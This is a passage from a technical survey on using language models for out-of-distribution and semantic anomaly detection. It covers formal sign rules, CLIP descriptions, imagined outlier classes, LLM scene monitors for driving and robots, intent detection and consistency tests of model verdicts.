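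Checking whether a priority-road sign is a yellow square takes only a step or two, so these results give no reason to expect a solver to be more accurate on traffic signs. The results are more relevant to a knowledge base in which one conclusion feeds into the next. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably reason through longer chains in words, so a solver likely now starts to help only at greater depths.

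The causes of the solver's errors are more encouraging for rules written in advance. The errors came mainly from translation, for example when a model defined the same predicate twice. The model in the experiment had to translate every new problem, but a designer needs to translate a knowledge base only once and can proofread the result, which removes much of the method's main weakness. The translator also doesn't have to be the largest model available. When paired with a solver, the best open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-5 on the standard benchmarks, while models with 1 to 4 billion often produced formulas that the solver could not read.

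### The choice of formal language

A language model may express the same rule correctly in one formal language and incorrectly in another. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate reasoning problems into four formal languages, using the same eight prompt styles for each language. A solver for each language then computed the answers. The table gives the average accuracy on two sets of problems.

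| Language | What it is | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Standard textbook notation | 65.3% |
| NLTK | First-order logic in the notation of a Python library | 60.4% |
| Answer set programming | Logic programming with two kinds of negation | 53.9% |
| Pyke | If-then rules for a Python reasoning engine | 45.8% |

The first two rows use the same logic and prover and differ only in notation. The 4.9-point gap between them is little more than one standard error if the two averages are treated as independent, so it may be due to chance. The 19.5-point gap between first-order logic and Pyke is about five standard errors. An earlier paper, *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), reported a difference of up to 53.2 points between answer set programming and Pyke.

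No language was best for every model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 6.8% in answer set programming and 54.9% in NLTK. DeepSeek-R1, given enough room to write out its reasoning, did best in answer set programming, at 88.8%. Beiser and colleagues suspect the differences depend on how much of each language was in a model's training data.

Many of the errors were small. In Pyke, models left out line breaks. In answer set programming, they combined the two kinds of negation into expressions that the solver rejects. In first-order logic and NLTK, they misplaced brackets or used a predicate with one argument in one place and two in another. A solver reports most such errors as soon as it loads the file, so a designer writing rules in advance can ask for another draft. A formula that runs but means the wrong thing is more dangerous, because the error can be found only by testing the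 formula on the ID data or reading it carefully.

Neither study tested Prolog, the language LogicOOD uses. On some tasks, Wang and colleagues had models write first-order logic instead, which a program then converted to Prolog. For traffic signs, an even simpler format is enough. The model can fill in a table with columns for class, colour and shape, which avoids bracket errors, and a short program can turn each row into a rule.

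### Class descriptions that help the classifier and hurt the detector

Formal rules require concept detectors, but models such as CLIP don't need them because they turn images and phrases into vectors that a program can compare directly. The simplest CLIP-style detector compares an image with the name of every ID class and rejects the image if no name matches it clearly better than the others. In all the experiments below, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted.

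Dai and colleagues supplemented class names with descriptions written by a language model, such as a long neck, webbed feet and black feathers for a black swan. They first used every description without checking it. Classification improved on all five ID datasets, but OOD detection got worse on four of them. With ImageNet as the ID data, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.0%, but the FPR95 rose from 42.7% to 49.0%. Detection improved only on birds, where the FPR95 fell from 7.1% to 4.7%.

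They attribute the damage to hallucinations, such as a "featherless head" for a hen, but these are probably only part of the cause. They found that descriptions raised the similarity between OOD images and the nearest ID class. A true description can do that too, since "small, black eyes" fits a goldfish and thousands of other animals. A phrase that raises several scores at once does little harm when a classifier chooses among known classes, but a detector has to decide whether any class fits at all, and the phrase makes it more likely to accept OOD images.

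Their filter tests whether repeated descriptions of a class pick out the same pictures. It works in four steps:

1. The language model writes several sets of descriptions for a class.
2. For each set, CLIP retrieves the 50 best-matching images from a pool of 50,000 unlabelled ones.
3. Two sets agree if the cosine similarity of their results is above 0.9, which means that they share more than 45 of the 50 images.
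4. The detector uses the descriptions only if at least half of the sets belong to one agreeing group. Otherwise it uses the class name alone.

The complete method also runs an object detector on each image and compares the names of the objects it finds with the descriptions. On ImageNet, its FPR95 was 37.7%. Removing the filter raised this to 47.9%, which was worse than using no descriptions at all (42.1%). The filter also did better than three alternatives based on the language model's own confidence, which gave between 40.8% and 41.6%.

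Like majority voting, the filter can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as giving hens a featherless head every time.

### Naming classes that might turn up

A language model can list unknown classes instead of describing the known ones. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a different prompt for each kind of test. For near-OOD inputs, the model lists things that look like each ID class. For far-OOD inputs, it first groups the ID classes into broad categories and then lists things that resemble those categories. If all the classes are birds, it lists bird species missing from the dataset.

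CLIP then compares each image with the ID names and the imagined ones together. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities $p$. Written as an outlier score, the formula is

$$D(x) = \beta \max_{k \in \text{imagined}} p_k(x) - \max_{i \in \text{ID}} p_i(x)$$

with $\beta = 0.25$ in the main experiments. Suppose a red octagonal company logo gets 0.45 for "stop sign", 0.15 for all other signs together and 0.40 for the imagined class "company logo". Without the imagined class, "stop sign" would have had 0.45 out of 0.60, or 75%. With it, the leading ID probability drops to 45%, and the score is 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.35. An ordinary stop sign with 0.80 and 0.04 scores −0.79, which is clearly lower.

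On far-OOD images, the average FPR95 over four ID datasets fell from 2.68% for a detector using only ID names to 0.21%. That comparison overstates the gain, because taking the highest similarity to an ID name, without a softmax, already gave 0.69%. Cao and colleagues also report that the FPR95 fell by 12.68 points with ImageNet as the ID data, by 2.13 points on near-OOD images, and by 3.59 points on unseen species and models within the same category. *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that work in this area has concentrated on far-OOD inputs, possibly at the expense of near-OOD ones. Its method uses a language model to write broader categories for the ID classes and descriptions of their backgrounds.

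Cao and colleagues also ran their detector with the true names of the OOD classes, which no real detector would have. With photographs of food as ID data and textures as OOD, the imagined names gave an FPR95 of 2.45% and the true names gave 0.59%. A better list of names would therefore have caught most of the textures that the imagined names missed.

An imagined name can also be wrong because it describes an ID class. The method removes imagined names that match an ID name, but it compares only the spelling. If the ID class is "give way sign" and the language model suggests "yield sign", the method keeps the suggestion, and every give-way sign gets a higher outlier score. The ID test for formal rules also works here. If photographs of ID classes often match an imagined name better than their own class name, the imagined name should be removed.

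### Cues that separate one class from its rival

In *PWLR*, Jia and Wang (2026) have a multimodal model write down what distinguishes each ID class from similar-looking classes. GPT-5.1 chose five such classes for each of 100 ImageNet classes, giving 500 ordered pairs. For each pair, it received two photographs of each class and wrote short phrases about visible parts of the first class that the second lacks. The instructions excluded backgrounds, people and locations. Merging duplicates left 10,890 phrases.

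The next step tests each phrase on ID images. A frozen image-text model compares the phrase with nine crops of each image and averages the scores of the best matches. The step keeps a phrase if it matches its own class better on average than it matches the rival and the remaining classes, and if the 25th percentile of its scores for its own class is above the 75th percentile for the others. This left 10,575 phrases, or 97%.

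Such a high pass rate may be due more to the test than to the phrases. Before comparing a phrase with an image, the system puts the class name in front of it, as in "a photo of an African grey with [phrase]". The name alone should match photographs of African greys better than photographs of other birds, so a meaningless phrase might pass too. Running random phrases through the same test would show how much it filters out.

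At run time, the detector keeps the five most likely classes for an image and checks the phrases that support each one against up to two close rivals. A class needs support against every rival checked, so the detector uses its weakest comparison. The final score combines this evidence with the match between the class and the whole image.

Jia and Wang added the method to two existing detectors, NegLabel and CSP, which compare images with long lists of non-ID labels. On three difficult OOD sets, the average FPR95 fell from 16.0% to 12.5% for NegLabel and from 17.8% to 13.4% for CSP. On near-OOD birds, CSP's FPR95 with the default image-text model fell only from 64.2% to 61.9%, so it still accepted most images of unfamiliar species.

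Two controls on NINCO, one of the difficult sets, help separate the possible causes. One removed the comparison with rivals, and the other assigned the rivals at random.

| Version | NegLabel: AUROC | NegLabel: FPR95 | CSP: AUROC | CSP: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.953 | 21.0% | 0.942 | 23.7% |
| No comparison with rivals | 0.956 | 20.3% | 0.946 | 22.0% |
| Random rivals | 0.961 | 19.2% | 0.957 | 21.0% |
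| Full method | 0.963 | 17.0% | 0.959 | 18.5% |

Random rivals kept at least about 80% of the AUROC gain, but only about half of the improvement in FPR95. Choosing the right rivals therefore seems to matter mainly for the hardest images. Which model wrote the phrases mattered less. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5.1, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B came close, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.956 on the two detectors.

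### Cost, unforeseen inputs and corrections

Writing all the phrases took 1,609 model calls and 5.7 hours, but this only had to be done once. A detector that calls a language model for every image would make as many calls in its first 1,609 images. Fewer calls would probably have been enough, since only 103 of the 500 pairs remained in use after the system dropped rivals that were not similar enough. At run time, the method took about 164 milliseconds per image on an older graphics card, compared with 37 for NegLabel and 85 for CSP. Rules for traffic signs need less computation at both stages, with 43 drafts to write in advance and one comparison per sign at run time.

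Human time can cost more than model calls. One person can check 43 rules against the German regulations, but nobody is likely to read 10,890 phrases. With that many, the quality of the knowledge depends on the automatic test, so the doubt about the 97% pass rate matters more.

Written knowledge that describes what is normal can catch outliers nobody foresaw. The 43 sign rules exclude 1,677 states without anyone having to think of them, and LogicAD rejects an insect in the breakfast box although no rule mentions insects. A list of imagined outlier classes helps only with inputs that resemble something on the list. The drawback of describing what is normal is that harmless novelties are rejected too. If a description of the breakfast box mentions a clementine and nobody has declared it the same as a tangerine, the prover reports an anomaly. A language model judging at run time would probably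 classify the clementine as harmless, but only if the state can contain new words and not just values from a fixed list.

Formal rules are the easiest to correct. After changing "white" to "yellow" in the priority-road rule, an engineer can rerun all 1,720 states and list every verdict that changed, and all of them will be about priority-road signs. By contrast, deleting "featherless head" from the description of a hen shifts a similarity score by an amount that nobody knows without measuring it. Adding a sentence about priority-road signs to the prompt of a run-time judge could change its verdict on any sign, so the engineer has to retest them all.

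A detector can also combine the two approaches. The solver handles every class that has a rule, and a language model handles the other classes. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's weighted rules had no basis for flagging an image in those classes. If the model keeps rejecting the same combination for one of them, the designer can ask it to draft a rule, then test the draft on ID photographs like any other rule.

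## Giving the language model the scene, image or text itself

A list of properties describes one object, but some inputs are unusual only because of how familiar objects are combined. In one incident, a Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car because a truck ahead was carrying real traffic lights, which were switched off. Other Teslas have braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. "Stop sign, red, octagon" correctly describes that picture and is a valid combination of properties, so no rule about colour or shape would reject it.

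*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes semantic anomalies as unusual combinations of things that are each in-distribution. Better confidence estimates wouldn't help detect them, because the classifier is right about each object.

A designer could add "on a billboard" to the list of properties, but this works only for arrangements somebody foresaw. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs, and the objects in each pair can be related in many ways. A sentence can easily describe an unforeseen relation, such as "a truck carrying traffic lights", which is a reason to give the language model a description of the whole scene, or the scene itself.

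### Describing a road scene in words

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor takes two images a second from a car's camera. OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector, compares each image with a long list of phrases that combine an object with a place, such as "near the road". The phrases that match go into a prompt. For each object, the language model answers four questions:

1. Is this common to see while driving?
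2. Can it influence the car's behaviour?
3. Can the car drive safely near it?
4. Could it cause an unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvre?

The model then labels each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon, which counts as an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light. The model is asked to judge whether something could mislead the car, not whether it appeared in the training data, so a strange but harmless object should be labeled normal.

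The experiments used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the driving simulator CARLA. Some drives had ordinary stop signs and traffic lights. Others had a billboard with a stop sign, a truck carrying a traffic light, or an out-of-place object such as an elephant or a boat. Elhafsi and colleagues ran the monitor twice, once with OWL-ViT's descriptions and once with correct descriptions.

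| Scene description | Anomalies caught | False alarms | False alarms on drives with ordinary traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OWL-ViT | 92% | 22% | 46% |
| Correct | 100% | 8% | 15% |

Most of the errors started in the perception step. OWL-ViT sometimes reported a real stop sign as an image on a billboard when the scene had no billboard. The language model then raised an alarm that would have been right if the description had been true.

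The language model also made mistakes. It flagged "a building by the road" because the building might block the car's view. It accepted a stop sign on a billboard, on the grounds that a self-driving car should recognise and obey stop signs. Ambiguous wording caused other errors. For example, the model took "house on the sidewalk" to mean that a house was obstructing the way.

The language model monitor caught far more semantic anomalies than two conventional detectors. A Mahalanobis score caught 48%, and SCOD, which estimates how uncertain a network is about its predictions, caught 30%. On ordinary drives, however, the task was to notice the object detector's mistakes. SCOD caught 80% of them with 46% false alarms, while the language model caught 9% with 42% false alarms, which is worse than raising alarms at random. The language model received only text, and a wrong description can still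 be plausible.

### Counting alarms by frame or by event

The 92% and 22% in the table are in different units. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at least once while it was in view, but every ordinary frame with an alarm counted as a separate false alarm.

Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, used the same simulated scenes but counted every frame. They gave the images directly to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which flagged 33% of the anomalous frames but only 12% of those with a stop sign on a billboard. Its false alarm rate was 3%.

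These results look much worse than those of the older model, but the difference may come largely from how detections are counted. If a model catches 33% of frames and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of six frames 91% of the time. At two images a second, six frames cover only three seconds of driving. Errors in neighbouring frames are surely correlated, so the real figure would be lower.

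False alarms accumulate the same way. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 22% false alarm rate per frame would raise at least one false alarm in 92% of ordinary five-second stretches, and one with a 3% rate would do so in 26%. A study of such a monitor should report both rates per event, or both per frame, along with the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

### Odd objects and actual failures

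Elhafsi and colleagues also tested the approach on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. They added either an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, or one that looked quite different. Given correct descriptions, the language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects, which is close to what a person would do.

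However, the alarms did not predict when the robot would fail. In trials with a lookalike on the table, the language model raised an alarm in 103 of the 114 that the robot completed (90%) and in 113 of the 136 that it failed (83%). The robot also failed about 30% of the time with no extra object present, and some failures, such as reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table, had no obvious cause. A language model can recognise what would confuse a person, but a neural network may fail for other reasons. Elhafsi and colleagues suggest telling the language model more about what the particular robot can and cannot do.

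*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a similar pipeline to driving with several newer language models. It also asks each model for a confidence score, which could let a designer adjust the threshold instead of relying on a fixed yes or no.

### A fast check followed by slower reasoning

A car can't wait long for a language model to write out its reasoning, so Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a fast stage that detects unusual scenes and a slow stage that assesses whether they are dangerous.

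The fast stage turns the description of the scene into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored embeddings of ordinary scenes. The simplest version of the score is

$$D(x) = -\max_{i} \cos(e_x, e_i)$$

where $e_x$ is the embedding of the new scene and $e_i$ that of the $i$-th stored one. A scene that closely resembles any stored scene gets a low score. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of the stored scenes, each compared with all the others. This is a feature-based score, but its features come from a language model and describe meaning instead of appearance. It also supplies something that a language model's general knowledge lacks, a record of what this particular robot has encountered.

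If the score exceeds the threshold, a generative language model receives the description and chooses whether to continue or take one of several safe alternatives. Sinha and colleagues measured the average time for each step on a small computer made for robots, except for the GPT models, which ran in the cloud. The last column gives the distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

| Step | Average time | Distance at 50 km/h |
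|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT finds the objects | 0.025 s | 0.3 m |
| MPNet, a small model, embeds the description | 0.028 s | 0.4 m |
| Mistral, a larger model, embeds the description | 0.32 s | 4.4 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons step by step | 3.10 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4 reasons step by step | 18.88 s | 262 m |

These times are from 2024 and will change with newer models and hardware, but the robot's behavior while it waits is a more lasting part of the design. Before any alarm, the planner follows only paths from which the robot can reach at least one safe alternative. After an alarm, it keeps the available alternatives within reach for as long as the language model might need, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that began to look for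 an escape only after the alarm succeeded 15% of the time.

The guarantee depends on knowing the longest possible delay. The simulation assumed that an answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds, less than half the average response time that Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A lost network connection could delay the answer beyond any limit, so the planner also needs a default action for when no answer comes.

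Reasoning step by step made the slow stage more accurate. In text descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly intervened in 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer immediately, these figures were 65% and 6%. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

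### How good the fast check is

On the CARLA scenes, the fast check with Mistral caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, while GPT-4 caught 74% with 19% false alarms. Sinha and colleagues conclude that comparing embeddings can beat generative reasoning. However, the embedding models received correct descriptions. When text-davinci-003 received correct descriptions in the earlier study, it did about as well, catching 100% with 8% false alarms. The two studies may have counted somewhat differently, but the main advantage of embeddings seems to be speed. The smaller MPNet was faster still but caught only 69% of the anomalies.

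A designer could embed the image itself instead of a description of it. With CLIP embeddings, the fast check caught 86% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate when the stored images came from the same routes as the test images. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the store, the false alarm rate rose to 57%, because CLIP embeddings also reflect buildings and scenery that are merely new. Descriptions in words leave out most of these differences, which is an advantage here.

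The fast check also limits which anomalies the slow stage can catch, since the language model never receives those that the fast check misses. If the fast check catches 95% of dangerous anomalies and the slow stage recognises 89% of those, the system catches about 85% overall. A threshold at the 95th percentile also falsely flags about 5% of ordinary scenes. At ten checks a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average, and each puts the robot into its cautious mode for several seconds. The alarms would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring frames are similar, but a robot in regular use would still need a higher threshold or a rule that several frames in a row must look unusual.

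### Showing the model the image

A multimodal model can judge the image without a separate description. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) gave such models a photograph, a list of 200 ImageNet classes and the option "none of these classes". The models had to state their confidence in every option. An image counts as OOD if none of the 200 classes receives high confidence.

The open models almost always gave a confidence of 0 or 100. This causes the same problem as a yes-or-no verdict, and several of them had an FPR95 of 100%. The models also chose "none of these classes" too rarely. InternVL2-26B, an open model with 26 billion parameters, chose it for only 27% of the OOD images.

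Reflexive Guidance, or ReGuide, gives the model better alternatives. The model first suggests names for 20 classes that resemble the photograph and 20 that do not. It then states its confidences again, with these 40 names added to the 200 classes. In one example, a model had labelled a photograph of a doughnut "bagel", the closest of the 200 classes. With "chocolate dipped donut" among the options, it chose that instead, which correctly marks the image as OOD because the name is not one of the 200 classes.

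The table shows the results on a sample of 4,170 images. The last two columns give the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% or 90% of ID images.

| Model | AUROC | OOD accepted at 95% | OOD accepted at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.899 | 19.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o with ReGuide | 0.946 | 25.7% | 4.0% |
| InternVL2-76B | 0.753 | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| InternVL2-76B with ReGuide | 0.906 | 64.4% | 8.9% |
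| InternVL2-26B | 0.631 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| InternVL2-26B with ReGuide | 0.932 | 10.3% | 10.2% |

The AUROC rose for all three models, but the FPR95 got worse for the two stronger ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a few ID photographs with doubtful labels, such as those showing several objects, for which a strong model generates a name that fits better than the official label and then selects that name. This explanation is plausible because the sample contained only 400 ID photographs, so the 95% threshold depends on the 20 or so with the worst scores. But cameras in real use also produce photographs of several objects, and rejecting them is a drawback whatever the reason.

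The scores also exclude every image for which the model gave an unusable answer, such as a refusal or an answer that named one class but gave another the highest confidence. GPT-4o gave usable answers for 88% of the images without ReGuide and 80% with it. A deployed detector has to handle every input, so a study should also report results with unusable answers counted as rejections.

### Suggesting names from words or from pictures

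The names in ReGuide come from the photograph under test. To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest names from the list of ID classes alone, much as Cao and colleagues did. These names raised the AUROC of InternVL2-26B from 0.631 to only 0.659, while names based on the photograph raised it to 0.932. ReGuide needs names for only one image at a time, but it calls the model twice per image.

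Xu and colleagues tried a compromise in January 2026. Their multimodal model suggests outlier names in advance, but it receives a typical photograph of each ID class along with the class name. CLIP then scores new images with the formula that Cao and colleagues used. On near-OOD images, names based on photographs lowered the average FPR95 from 6.69% to 4.51%. The true names of the OOD classes would have lowered it to 0.20%.

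For far-OOD images, showing the model ID photographs made its suggestions worse, because it kept naming things that looked like the photographs. In Xu and colleagues' solution, the model proposes a distant class in words, an image generator draws it, and the drawing is shown to the model before it makes its final suggestion. This helped much less, lowering the FPR95 from 58.3% to 57.3% in the best case with ImageNet as the ID data. With birds as the ID data, suggestions from text alone gave a slightly lower FPR95 than suggestions made with the drawings (3.8% against 3.9%) when both methods used 12 names per class, and random dictionary words gave 4.3%.

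Their claim that knowledge in text isn't enough therefore has good support for near-OOD images but little for far-OOD ones. This makes sense because a class name rules out most unrelated things, while telling two similar objects apart often depends on visual details that nobody writes down. The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which were old by 2026, and a stronger model might also suggest better names from text.

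### Checking an image against written rules

In a factory, the designer often knows exactly what a correct product looks like. Fučka and Skočaj (2025), in *Detekcija Logičnih Anomalij z Uporabo Velikih Jezikovnih Modelov* (Slovenian for "Detection of Logical Anomalies Using Large Language Models"), gave multimodal models a photograph and a few written rules, such as "each screw should have exactly one head", but no example photographs. The models either answered immediately or first described the relevant parts of the photograph. The model also makes the final judgment, whereas LogicAD passes the description to a theorem prover.

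The table gives the AUROC on two datasets. MVTec LOCO has five kinds of product, including a breakfast box and a bag of screws, while CAD-SD has one.

| Model | MVTec LOCO: direct | MVTec LOCO: description first | CAD-SD: direct | CAD-SD: description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.581 | 0.627 | 0.643 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.860 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.994 |

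Since the models answered only yes or no, the AUROCs for GPT-4o with a description mean that its rejection rate was higher for faulty products than for correct ones, by about 99 percentage points on CAD-SD and 40 on MVTec LOCO. The difference was only 18 points for a box of pushpins, where its AUROC was 0.590. Written rules are of limited use if the model can't reliably detect whether the product follows them.

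Asking for intermediate steps helped on road scenes too. *CoT-Segmenter* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 describe what is normal in a scene, list what deviates from it and then name the oddest object. Another model outlined that object. On difficult scenes, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines averaged 0.838, compared with 0.380 when GPT-4 named the object directly.

But Song and colleagues also got 0.790 without a language model, by giving the outlining model the fixed phrase "OOD object". The reasoning therefore added much less than it appeared to in the first comparison. They also chose the outlining model's thresholds separately for each image to get the best result, which requires knowing the correct outline in advance.

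### Unfamiliar requests in text

A text classifier's input is already in words. A common application is an assistant that sorts customers' requests into a fixed list of intents, such as sending or cancelling a transfer. *Beyond the Known* (2024) describes an early prompt for ChatGPT that lists every supported intent with examples. The model must return one of the intents or "unknown".

Near-OOD requests are hard to detect. Suppose a bank's assistant can send and cancel transfers, and a customer asks why a transfer hasn't arrived. The request uses the same vocabulary as the known intents, and a language model could interpret "cancel a transfer" broadly enough to include it. Classifying it correctly depends on how the bank has defined each intent, as well as on what the customer means. Definitions that state what an intent excludes would probably help more than extra examples of what it includes.

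Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, studied this case with GPT-4o, using three public datasets, three of their own and ten methods or prompts. They also examined the effect of increasing the number of known intents. They prefer a hybrid of small trained classifiers, which are good at recognising known intents, and language models, which generalise better to unknown ones. They report that the hybrid is cheaper than using a language model alone and works with smaller language models without losing performance.

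Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, measure how uncertain the ordinary classifier is about a request and pass uncertain requests to a fine-tuned language model. This resembles the fast and slow stages for robots, except that Sinha and colleagues' fast stage measures how unusual a scene is, while the router relies on the classifier's uncertainty. If the classifier confidently labels the question about a missing transfer as "cancel a transfer", the language model never receives it, so the system retains the weakness of confidence scores that the language model was supposed to remedy. Sending a random sample of confident cases to the language model as well would show how often such errors occur.

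### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

With concept detectors, a person can correct the detected state and rerun the reasoner to find out whether the detectors or the reasoner made the error. Elhafsi and colleagues could do the same with scene descriptions. A single multimodal model that goes directly from image to verdict produces no intermediate description to correct.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o rejected a photograph of a centipede, although "centipede" was one of the 200 classes. Its stated reason was that the image showed something like a millipede and that no class matched. GPT-4o may have made an error of perception and misidentified the animal, or it may have recognised the animal well enough but applied the class name too narrowly or overlooked the name in the long list. The explanation doesn't show which happened, because a model's stated reason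 can have little to do with how it reached its answer.

A detector can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Ronecker and colleagues tested one that compares parts of an image with parts of ordinary scenes and marks whatever is new. In some scenes with traffic lights on a truck, it marked only the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, which was absent from the ordinary scenes. The alarm counted as correct, but the detector would presumably have flagged the Cybertruck without the traffic lights too. Asking a multimodal model to mark what caused its alarm, and grading the mark as well as the verdict, would expose some of these cases.

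One way to restore the separation between description and reasoning is to use two calls. The first turns the image into a description, and the second judges the description without the image. Fučka and Skočaj's method includes the image in the second call, so correcting the description would not isolate the reasoning. Leaving the image out would isolate it, but the second call would then lack any detail missing from the description.

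Even this separation is incomplete for semantic anomalies. Someone who writes "a picture of a stop sign on a billboard" has already identified the sign as a picture, which leaves only the step of inferring that it isn't an instruction to drivers. Text-davinci-003's 100% result with correct descriptions therefore doesn't show that it could interpret the same scenes from pixels. Using a single model for both tasks may also hide contradictions, as the shared encoder did for traffic signs.

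More reasoning doesn't reliably make up for weak perception. *OODBench* (2026) asks multimodal models whether an image contains a certain object. On a hard set of OOD images, several models from 2024 performed about 20% to 30% worse than on ID images. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised precision by between 12% and 23% for three models, but recall stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models made fewer false claims that an object was present but didn't find more of the objects that were there.

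### Tests on classes that the model already knows

OOD has a clear meaning for a classifier trained to recognise 43 road signs, but a much less clear one for a multimodal model trained on a large part of the internet. Kim and colleagues therefore define an OOD image as one whose true class isn't in the list in the prompt, though the model may know that class well. In one of their examples, InternVL2-26B correctly rejected a photograph of a caracal, and its explanation identified the animal as a caracal, a wild cat from Africa and the Middle East.

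A language model can help when the unexpected inputs are things that many people have photographed and described. For example, a model that can recognize a caracal can correct a classifier that can't. But a high score on such a test may not carry over to objects absent from the model's training data, such as a new kind of vehicle or an unusual fault in a machine. This problem particularly affects ReGuide, which works best when the model can suggest the right name for the object. If it can't, it might choose the most similar ID class.

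The test images may also have been in the language model's training data. ImageNet and several common OOD datasets have been public for years, often with their labels. The driving scenes recreate incidents that people had discussed online before the experiments. The green balloon in the prompt is also a hint, because it too is something a car could mistake for a traffic signal. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the model's explanations often followed the examples closely.

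The newest named model in these experiments is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors than the experiments found. Some weaknesses in perception have persisted, though, such as the miscounting of unusual parts in Alzahrani and colleagues' 2026 test. The public test sets have also had more time to enter the training data of newer models, so a better score on an old benchmark could come from better judgement, greater familiarity with the test or both.

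A designer can make new test images to check whether a language model's success at detecting out-of-distribution inputs depends on recognising them. For road signs, one set could contain real foreign signs and another could contain invented signs with colours and symbols that no country uses. Both sets are out of distribution for a classifier trained on German signs, but only the foreign signs have names and descriptions online. If the language model rejects the foreign signs much more often than equally conspicuous invented ones, its success depends on recognising the signs, and its benchmark score is a poor guide to how it would handle something new.

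## Testing whether the language model's verdicts are consistent

A solver always rejects a blue stop sign, whatever order its properties are listed in, but a language model might reject "blue and octagonal" and accept "octagonal and blue". A designer can test for such inconsistencies without knowing the right answers, because two questions with the same meaning must have the same answer. If two wordings get different verdicts on 4% of states, one of the two verdicts is wrong for each of those states, so the error rate averaged over the two wordings is at least 2%.

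Consistency tests can reveal that a language model reasons badly, but passing them doesn't show that it reasons well, because a model can make the same mistake however the question is worded. For example, a model that rejected every state would be perfectly consistent but useless. Showing that a model reasons well requires comparing its verdicts with known answers.

### Five tests and what counts as a pass

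| Test | What to send | Pass criterion for one state |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same prompt 20 times | All 20 verdicts agree |
| Reword | Five wordings that a person has checked for equal meaning | All five verdicts agree |
| Reorder | The class, colour and shape in all six orders | All six verdicts agree |
| Negate | "Could a German sign look like this?" and "Is it impossible for a German sign to look like this?" | The answers are opposite |
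| Add a constraint | A rejected state with one more rule in the prompt, for five different rules | The model rejects it every time |

For the detector as a whole, a reasonable standard is that all 43 valid states pass the first four tests and a random sample of 300 invalid states passes all five. The valid states need the stricter check because wrong rejections do more harm than wrong acceptances. The exact numbers are a starting point. Even after 20 identical verdicts, the model could still give the opposite verdict up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

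### Repeating, rewording and reordering

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

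The answers differ because computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. After Thinking Machines made the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 shorter answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

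Such differences are less likely to change a one-word verdict than one that follows written reasoning, because two runs can diverge at any word of the reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so the repeat test should mainly pick out borderline states. The designer also needs to repeat the test when the serving software changes, even if the model doesn't. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only this software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

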